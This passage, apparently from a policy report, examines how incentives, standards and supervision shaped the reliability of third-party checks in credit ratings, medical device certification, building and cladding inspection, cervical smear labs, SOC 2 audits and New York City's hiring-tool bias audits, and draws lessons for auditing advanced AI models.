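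Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), companies' ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average, as if one company in five had moved up one step, such as from A− to A. When they compared each company only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was less statistically certain.

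Ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, companies with a poor ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good ("investment-grade") one when Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely when it had a large share. Defaults do not seem to have become harder to predict in general, since companies' accounts still predicted them just as well.

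Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation. Moody's and S&P rated almost all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the company paid, so a company could not suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would have protected. The formal standards were also loose. S&P's definition of its top rating referred to an "extremely strong" capacity to pay and gave no maximum default rate.

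Later research disputes or complicates the finding. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the same market and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. If this is right, Fitch may have grown faster in industries where ratings were going to rise anyway. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

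In some related markets, competition appears to have helped. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2008 study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated. They also cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition had good effects among analysts who recommend shares. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the analysts make short-term predictions that soon turn out right or wrong, whereas a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove wrong.

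Who pays the agency may therefore matter more than the number of agencies. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

### Factory audits and financial audits

Many brands send auditors to the factories that supply them, to check working conditions against a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the factory before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

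These results support rules on competence as well as independence, but they do not prove that any one factor caused auditors to miss violations. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might have better working conditions, and a returning team might find fewer problems because the factory fixed them after the first visit. A count of reported violations cannot rule out these explanations, whereas a second measurement at the same plant could in Gujarat.

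American listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported the idea.

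Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, so the board could inspect some auditors of American-listed foreign companies but not others. If inspection makes auditors stricter, the auditors it could inspect should be more willing to warn that a client might go out of business. Comparing the two groups would give only indirect evidence, because countries that kept inspectors out may also differ in other ways that affect audits.

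Inspecting checkers might improve their checks even if the company being checked still chooses and pays them. New York's garages are a reason for caution, since some competed for customers by being lenient despite yearly state audits.

### Missing standards or a captive checker

Weak checks were common in Gujarat and persisted in New York even though both had detailed standards, which suggests that missing standards are not the only cause.

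| Market | Standard for what was checked | Rules for the checker | Who chose and paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, old system | Numerical limits for each pollutant | Degrees, recertification, limits on repeat audits | The plant |
| Emissions tests in New York | Pass or fail, based on the car's own computer | Licence, set procedure, yearly state audits | The driver, at a fixed price |
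| Corporate credit ratings | Grades defined in words | Federal recognition of agencies | The company paid; the two largest agencies rated nearly every bond anyway |
| Factory audits | Codes of conduct | Auditors' training varied | The buyer or the supplier paid |
| Audits of American listed companies | Detailed accounting rules | Auditing standards, registration and, since the 2002 law, inspection | The company |

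The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence because the pollution limits and the auditors' qualifications were the same in both systems. Most of the false reports disappeared when the researchers changed who chose, paid and re-checked the auditors. A law could therefore set a precise pass mark and strict qualifications for auditors and still get unreliable checks.

Even so, standards appear to make bad checks easier to detect or harder to produce. The re-checks in Gujarat worked only because everyone agreed on what to measure, where and how. In New York, a tighter rule about self-checks seems to have prevented much of the leniency, even though drivers could still choose any garage. But somebody has to look for bad checks and have a reason to act on them.

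None of these studies covers the opposite case, in which an independent party pays the checker but nobody has defined a good check. Such a checker would have less reason to be lenient, but its clients and the regulator could not easily tell whether it was competent.

In a separate 2013 paper on the old market in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. False reports were still common, but the premium suggests that some companies wanted honest audits even in a badly corrupted market.

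### How well the findings apply to AI

The Gujarat trial had 473 plants and about 40 audit firms. A law on the most advanced AI models might cover about six developers, with perhaps four firms qualified to audit them. If a regulator re-checked 20% of the yearly audits, as in Gujarat, it would re-check about one a year and might take a decade to discover which auditor was careless. To find out sooner, it would need to re-check nearly all the audits, which might be affordable because there are so few.

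Random assignment would also be weaker in such a small market. Each auditor would return to the same developer about once every four years, and the developer could reward a lenient auditor with consulting work in the meantime. If developers chose their own auditors, the pressure to be lenient could be greater than it is for New York garages. A garage that fails a car risks losing one driver out of hundreds, but an auditor with three AI clients may lose a third of its income if one leaves.

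Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that a market with few checkers could have an advantage if each had a valuable reputation to protect. But an AI audit that misses a rare danger, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, might never be exposed, or only by a disaster. An audit that misses a common failure, such as a chatbot giving users bad medical advice, would be exposed much sooner.

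The second measurement would be the hardest part of the Gujarat trial to copy in AI audits. Two honest teams that sample the same pipe ten days apart should get similar results, but two honest teams that try to break the same AI model may get very different ones, because one thinks of an attack that the other does not. The developer may also have updated the model between the two tests. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a re-check, the auditors might learn to run the tests they expected the second team to run, and both teams could miss the same danger.

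How much this matters depends on what the law asks the checker to do. In an Illinois audit, a second auditor could inspect the same test records and staff interviews, so re-checks could work nearly as well as they did in Gujarat. Content classifiers are also fairly easy to re-check, since two testers can run the same messages through the same software. Re-checks may work less well for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, which is much less like measuring soot, as the Gujarat auditors did.

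Planted faults could replace the second measurement for that kind of judgement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An auditor that missed a planted fault could not explain the miss as an honest difference of opinion, although finding planted faults would not prove that it could find unfamiliar ones.

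Better incentives might also improve AI checks less than they improved pollution audits. The auditors in Gujarat already knew how to take accurate readings and started doing so when their incentives changed. AI testers who are honest, well paid and independent may still not know how to find a dangerous ability.

Even an accurate check changes little unless someone acts on it. Gujarat's regulator could shut down plants, and the plants most likely to face severe penalties cut pollution the most. The Illinois law lets the state fine developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't let the state block a model's release because of poor audit results.

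## Case histories from four other industries

In Gujarat, engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' readings to estimate how many were false. In most industries, bad checks come to light less systematically, through an accident, a leak or a newspaper investigation. That happened with medical devices in Europe, building safety in England and cancer screening in the United States, and it may have happened with computer security reports in 2026. These cases show how bad checks occurred despite rules meant to prevent them, and what lawmakers tried next.

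### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, a company that made breast implants had to hire a notified body before it could attach the CE mark. The directive required the same professional integrity of these bodies as the AI Act now does. It allowed them to visit factories without warning but did not oblige them to.

The French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit it. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never checked PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, surgeons had given PIP implants to at least 300,000 women worldwide. A British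 government review found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

PIP went bankrupt, so Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. They had to take "all the steps necessary" only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. A body that did little checking was unlikely to find such evidence, so the directive made a superficial check legally safer than it should have been.

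The court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients but left national law to decide whether patients could sue them, and national courts disagreed with each other. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had ruled the other way. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In 2021 a Paris appeal court confirmed that TÜV Rheinland was liable to some of the victims. That was more than a decade after the fraud came to light, and a penalty that late probably did little to make other notified bodies stricter in the meantime.

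For a 2012 investigation by the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph*, reporters invented a company and a metal hip implant, and gave notified bodies a file modelled on a real implant that its maker had recalled. A Czech body was willing to approve the design. This failure is harder to blame on fraud than the PIP case, in which the company lied to its notified body. Like a real company, the reporters could approach several bodies and needed only one to agree, so the investigation shows that a lenient body was available, but not that most bodies were lenient.

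The EU responded by changing how countries designate notified bodies and what the bodies must do. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies. Under a 2017 regulation, which applied from May 2021, a notified body must inspect each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years, and test samples of its devices. The regulation also required every notified body to apply for designation again.

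About 80 notified bodies certified devices in 2012. Only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it began to apply, and about 50 had by 2025. Manufacturers often waited more than a year for a certificate. By October 2022 they had filed about 8,100 applications and received fewer than 2,000 certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028 to prevent shortages. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation.

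Unannounced visits and product tests address the weaknesses that PIP exploited, but it is less clear that the reform has made devices safer overall. An implant can take ten years to fail, and many older devices are still on sale under their old certificates. The delays caused by the reform are much better documented than its safety benefits. The shortage of notified bodies under the AI Act could cause similar delays.

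### Competition between building inspectors in England

In England, building control inspectors check building work against national regulations. Laboratories and certifiers check products such as cladding. A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017, and a public inquiry into it found serious failings in both kinds of check.

The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up on the inquiry's recommendation, describes how a competitive market for inspection developed. The Building Act 1984 let builders hire a private inspector instead of using the local council. Private inspectors needed approval, at first from the government and later from a single designated body. In 2012 and 2013 the government removed several stages at which builders had to notify the council, which gave inspectors more freedom to decide how often to visit.

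The inquiry concluded that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, which conflicted with their duty to the public. Councils had a similar conflict because they competed for the same work. The panel found that competition could drive fees below the cost of a proper inspection and encourage lighter checks. It heard of standard houses and extensions that inspectors had visited only at completion, too late to notice structural defects. The panel relied largely on such testimony, so its report cannot show how often these failures occurred.

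The enforcement rules gave private inspectors another reason to be lenient. Only councils can order a builder to correct or stop work. A private inspector who wants formal action must hand the project back to the council, and the panel heard that some may delay doing so to protect their relationships with clients.

At Grenfell, however, the inspectors were public employees. The council owned the tower, and its building control department approved the refurbishment that added the combustible cladding. Banning private inspectors would not have prevented that conflict of interest. The panel wants all inspectors, public or private, to be independent of the organisation whose work they check.

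The Building Safety Act 2022 required all inspectors to register and created a national regulator, which took over building control for high-rise residential buildings. Developers of these buildings can no longer choose who checks their work. The change also brought delays, and in 2025 many approvals that should have taken 12 weeks took more than twice as long.

For most other buildings, the builder still chooses who inspects the work. The panel wrote that nobody designing a system from scratch would let companies choose their own regulator. It recommended that new public bodies assign inspectors according to competence, capacity and risk, with set fees and compulsory inspections at important stages. Under this proposal, builders could state a preference during the transition. In its initial response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), the UK government accepted the panel's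 diagnosis but promised only further analysis and, where necessary, consultation on its recommendations.

### The accreditation of Grenfell's cladding certifier

Grenfell Tower's cladding is a test case for whether accreditation can ensure good checks. The panels had a plastic core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Their manufacturer, Arconic, sold them in Britain with a certificate that the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, had issued in January 2008. The law did not require this certificate, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) calls such certificates a "powerful marketing tool". Arconic sent a copy to the cladding contractor in 2014 to support using the panels on the tower.

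Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into boxes called cassettes and hang them on rails. Arconic had commissioned fire tests on both versions in 2004, but gave the BBA fire classifications only for the riveted one. The panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes. The BBA also let Arconic negotiate the wording of the certificate, and kept it in force after Arconic failed to answer requests for information during a review between 2013 and 2015.

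The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, accredited the BBA under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard that Europe's accreditation bodies favour for AI notified bodies. UKAS also accredited BRE, a former government laboratory that ran large-scale fire tests on other products. UKAS is a non-profit, but most of its income comes from fees paid by the organisations it accredits.

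UKAS was supposed to review each accredited activity at least once every four years. The inquiry found that UKAS assessed the BBA's certification of wall and cladding products only once between 2008 and 2016. Over the same period it watched BRE carry out one large-scale fire test. It rarely made unannounced visits, and it relied on the BBA and BRE to record and report their own serious mistakes. In 2014 the BBA learned that its certificate for an insulation product contained a very serious misstatement about fire performance, but it neither told UKAS nor recorded the mistake where UKAS would find it.

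UKAS also tended to examine the BBA's procedures rather than the technical judgements behind its certificates. The BBA's 2006 contract with Arconic listed topics such as "behaviour under fire" but gave no method for assessing them. An assessor could therefore confirm that the BBA had covered a topic without learning whether it had done so properly.

UKAS's review after the fire weakens the argument that accreditation would have worked if UKAS had followed its own policies. UKAS visited the BBA in July and August 2017 to examine the Grenfell panels' certificate. In July it required only two corrections to the certificate, both of which the BBA was already making. The assessors overlooked the missing evidence for cassettes and reported that suitable test data supported the certificate. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, which UKAS's conflict-of-interest policy allowed because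 it required a gap of only two years.

In 2021 a UKAS assessor found weaknesses in BRE's documentation and internal audits, and recommended considering suspension if they recurred. BRE objected. UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting the assessor, then later withdrew that as well, leaving its criticisms for the next routine assessment. UKAS has since changed several of its procedures, and said in its statement on the inquiry's report that it has learned "important lessons" from the fire.

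The inquiry concluded that UKAS "left a great deal to trust". It also criticised the arrangement itself, because UKAS's only enforcement powers were to suspend or withdraw accreditation, and a certifier that disliked its demands could operate without accreditation if its customers would accept that. A law that made accreditation compulsory would close off that option, but it would not make the accreditor look more closely at the checks.

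The inquiry wanted a new national construction regulator to take over the testing and certification of products. The UK government decided to leave this work with private bodies, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In a February 2026 white paper, it instead proposed that the regulator approve every third-party certification scheme and require schemes to be more open about what they cover. Inside Housing's *Government unveils reforms of construction product regime* reported that all British conformity assessment bodies would also need a licence, and that the government would develop some testing capacity of its own. It is too early to judge these changes, which would give the government more power over certifiers but still let manufacturers choose and pay them.

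### Cervical smear laboratories in the United States

A Pap test can reveal abnormal cervical cells before they become cancer. A technician examines a slide that may hold tens of thousands of cells, and only a few may be abnormal. In the 1980s, American doctors sent slides to laboratories of their choice, and some laboratories competed by charging low prices and reading slides very quickly. Neither the doctor nor the patient could easily tell a careful reading from a careless one. If a technician missed a cancer, the patient might learn of it only years later.

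Before 1988, federal quality rules covered only a minority of laboratories, and no national law limited how many slides a technician could read in a day. In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide, and that some technicians read several times as many slides as professional guidelines recommended. Paying by the slide rewarded speed, and technicians faced no immediate consequences for missing a cancer.

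Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which extended federal rules to almost every laboratory that tests human samples. Under the law and its regulations, one person may read at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to read that many, or just under five minutes per slide. Laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the slides that technicians judged normal. When a patient is found to have a serious abnormality, they must also re-examine her normal slides from the previous five years.

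The law also required proficiency tests for the people who read the slides, "to the extent practicable, under normal working conditions". A national test did not begin until 2005, 17 years after the law. One reason for the delay was that each glass slide is unique, and the organisers needed thousands on which experts agreed. Anyone testing AI checkers would also need many cases with agreed answers.

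Everyone who reads smears must take the test each year. It has ten slides, and the pass mark is 90%. Those who fail can try again, but after repeated failures they must stop reading slides until they have had more training.

In 2005 about 9% failed at the first attempt, including about a third of the pathologists who screened slides without a technician's help. These results suggest that the test identified a group who needed more practice or training. Pass rates rose the following year, but perhaps partly because people had become used to the test.

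Ten slides are also too few to reliably distinguish good readers from mediocre ones. If all slides counted equally, someone who classified 95% of slides correctly would still fail about 9% of the time, while someone who classified 80% correctly would pass about 38% of the time. The actual scoring was more complicated, and missing a cancer or a serious abnormality meant automatic failure. The overall failure rate in 2005 was therefore about what this simplified calculation would predict if every reader classified 95% of slides correctly. The higher failure rate among pathologists working alone is better evidence that skill varied.

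The test conditions were also easier than those of normal work. People knew they were being tested and had two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes each. The test could detect someone who did not recognise abnormal cells, but not a competent technician who rushed at work. The workload limit and the second look at normal slides address rushing more directly.

There is little direct evidence that the proficiency test has prevented cancers. Deaths from cervical cancer had been falling for decades before the law. Laboratories also adopted better ways to prepare slides in the 1990s and later added tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancers. Critics of the proficiency test, including many pathologists, wanted to replace it with continuing education. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in 2008, but the Senate did not.

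The workload limit probably did more to stop the worst practices, because a laboratory that obeyed it could no longer sell readings that took a minute each. But a legal maximum can become a target. A professional task force later recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day for technicians who use computer-assisted screening.

### SOC 2 reports and the allegations against Delve

Business customers often require companies to have a SOC 2 report, though American law generally does not. In the report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. A "Type II" report covers whether the company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria and sets the profession's rules on independence and evidence. Accounting firms also periodically review one another's work.

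The criteria leave companies a lot of freedom to design their own controls, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Customers want to see a report, but few can tell how carefully the auditor worked. Oliver calls the result a "checkbox exercise" in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*.

Software companies have made the process cheaper by collecting evidence automatically and introducing clients to auditors. One of them, Delve, raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a SOC 2 Type II report and other certifications, according to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another compliance vendor, Captain Compliance. Automation can save work without weakening an audit, so a low price is not evidence of fraud.

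In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* that the company of that name gave clients invented evidence of board meetings, tests and procedures, and that its partner auditors approved reports without doing the checks. DeepDelver said Delve was in effect the auditor, although the reports were presented as independently verified. The allegations drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' summary of the investigation, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports examined were nearly identical.

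Delve disputes the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

Templates could explain much of the similarity. Auditors use standard wording for their opinions, and companies that use the same software may have many of the same controls. But templates would not explain identical test results for companies with different systems, or a conclusion written before the auditor had seen any evidence. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers, which should show what they tested and when. Oliver found the allegations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them either.

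Some clients announced moves to rival platforms, and Captain Compliance reports that Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Neither event proves the allegations, because customers and investors may leave a company just to protect their own reputations. Moving to a rival would not change the incentives much, since the client would still pay for its own report.

If the allegations are true, the clients may also be victims. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, notes that companies relying on flawed certifications may face legal liability. Corporate Compliance Insights describes the accusers as former customers, which suggests that at least some buyers wanted a real check. They would have been like Akerlof's used-car buyers rather than companies looking for a lenient auditor.

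The case also involves an intermediary, the platform, which economic models of ratings mostly leave out. If a platform sends an auditor 300 clients a year, the auditor may worry more about losing the platform than any one client. A rule that bars a company from choosing a lenient auditor would achieve little if the platform made the choice for it. Lawmakers who want independent AI audits may therefore need to cover firms that prepare companies for an audit and then recommend the auditor.

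### What the cases share, and the missing successes

All four industries had rules or professional standards for checkers, although those for smear laboratories were patchy before 1988. TÜV Rheinland was officially designated, the BBA was accredited, and SOC 2 auditors must belong to a regulated profession. These credentials established who could do the work but gave much less assurance that they did it carefully.

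Another common weakness was reliance on documents. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system but did not examine the implants, and UKAS reviewed the BBA's procedures more closely than its technical judgements. The Delve allegations also concern documents that supposedly described work nobody had done. The rule that laboratories must re-examine slides avoids this weakness because the second reader looks at the same cells as the first. An AI audit that relied on a developer's test records would have the same weakness as the audits of PIP, unless the auditor repeated some of the tests.

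The body that supervised the checkers was not the first to make the problem public in any of these cases. A French medical regulator exposed PIP, a fire exposed the failures at Grenfell, a journalist exposed the smear laboratories, and anonymous accusers made the allegations about Delve. This suggests that supervisors were not looking in the right places, but it could also result from how people choose case histories, since there is usually no scandal to write about when a supervisor quietly finds and removes a bad checker.

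The same selection problem affects the cases as a whole. Notified bodies have probably turned away many dangerous devices, and certifiers have probably refused misleading claims about cladding, but such refusals get little publicity and don't lead to public inquiries. A handful of scandals could occur whether 1 certifier in 10 is careless or 1 in 1,000, because careless certifiers become widely known only if they happen to miss a serious danger.

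Investigators also look much harder after a disaster. The Grenfell inquiry went through years of UKAS's records and found missed assessments and overlooked errors. A similar search might find comparable lapses at accreditors whose certifiers have never had an accident. If so, such lapses would be less useful for predicting disasters than they appear.

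## AI audits already done under legal mandates

Two laws have already made companies hire outside auditors to examine automated systems. New York City has enforced a requirement for yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. New York's law sets no pass mark and requires no qualifications for auditors, so it should be a good place to see whether auditors compete to offer the cheapest check. But most of the employers that researchers examined there had not published an audit.

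### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

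The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the "impact ratio". The hiring tool in the earlier EU example shortlisted 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75.

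Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. The city's law has no such threshold, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although someone could still sue the employer under other anti-discrimination laws. One of the city's own examples of a valid audit includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

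If a tool gives applicants a score, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the employer interviews the top 200:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
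| Scored above the median (what the auditor counts) | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| Scored in the top 200 (who gets an interview) | 130 | 70 | 0.54 |

The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.

### Who can be an auditor

The city defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on the audit. The definition excludes anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for, or has a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor. The city requires no training or experience and keeps no list of approved auditors, so someone who has never done an audit can qualify.

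Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing data. They must normally use records of how the tool treated real applicants, but if there are too few for a "statistically significant" audit, they can use test data. The city has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data because it wanted to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices". In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence.

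*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews from the second half of 2023 with 16 experts and practitioners, including people who did these audits. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Several auditors had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and two said that consulting paid better than auditing. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit, on the theory that it was independent. The city's definition seems to rule this out, since the department's staff work for the employer.

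### Employers with no public audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as job applicants would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

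These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have used it in a way that the law doesn't cover. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to the software's score and a recruiter's rating can avoid the audit, as long as the score cannot overrule the recruiter. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

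Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City. In 2024, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also described employers giving up the tools. Avoiding the tools could help applicants if the software was biased, or harm them if the recruiters who replaced it were worse.

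Several auditors told the researchers that some employers with tools covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that posts a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and its lawyers may think a fine from the city is the smaller risk.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. If an employer had a 1% chance of paying that much, its expected fine would be about $5,500. An audit that cost more than this would be a poor investment for an employer that cared only about the city's penalties, even if the audit created no risk of a lawsuit.

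Selective posting can also make hiring software look fairer than it is. The 18 reports included 13 unique ones, in which only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

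### The quality of the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for published audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits of individual tools and positions. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had a published audit.

A few of these audits seem to have been nearly worthless. In one, the auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for imaginary applicants, so the impact ratios calculated from them did not measure the hiring tool at all. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Only about 16% of the reports relied on test data, while 75% used records from real applicants. In the rest, the source was unclear.

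Audits based on real applicants had problems too. In 83% of all the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and a few audits lacked this information for most applicants. Suppose a tool selects 20% of men and 180 of 1,000 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. If another 200 applicants did not give their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 180 ÷ 1,200, or 15%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

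Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits that gave enough detail. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though they consider it unlikely that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Missing data is not necessarily the auditor's fault, because applicants may refuse to give their race and the city forbids auditors to guess it. Groves and colleagues nevertheless heard of auditors who inferred race or sex from names, and of a client that had no data on sex and assumed half its applicants were women because half the country is.

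Other mistakes were easy to avoid. In some reports, a group's selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. Employers left the date they began using the tool out of 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

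Some auditors did more than the law required. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by Lam and colleagues, describes bias audits that also examine the risks a tool poses and how the company manages them. Software vendors commissioned some of the first audits, although they had no legal duty to do so. A vendor may want a report to show customers, which gives it a commercial reason to pay for an audit that is credible, or at least favourable.

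It is hard to tell how much of the poor work was due to low effort and how much to inexperience. Even in 2025, practitioners disagreed about which skills an auditor needed. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that AI assessors should know about technology, law and risk management but disagreed about how much of each was necessary and how to apply it.

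### Unfavourable results and weak enforcement

Auditors reported unfavourable numbers. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure from Wright and colleagues, because they counted individual ratios and one audit can contain dozens. Auditors paid by plants in Gujarat mostly reported favourable results, perhaps because the plants had to meet a limit. New York employers have no such limit to meet, so they have less reason to want a lenient auditor.

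A low ratio may also be due to chance when a group is small. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. A good auditor would explain this and might recommend collecting more data before changing the tool.

The law only requires the employer to publish the audit's results, so even a perfect audit need not change anything. The city reasoned that publicity would put pressure on employers and help applicants decide where to apply. This seems unlikely to work if trained students struggle to find the reports. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they found explained enough to guide an applicant's decision.

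The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, also missed many possible violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

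The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the agency. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

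Enforcement may be getting stricter. Sam Levine, who became the agency's commissioner in early 2026, has more money and staff than before. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement. That advice concerns the agency's work in general, so it is only weak evidence that employers will face more scrutiny over their hiring tools.

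### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it much harder for a company to decide that it doesn't need an audit. The act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission designates which ones qualify. Under Article 37, each must pay for an outside audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including those on illegal content, advertising and recommender systems (the software that chooses what users see).

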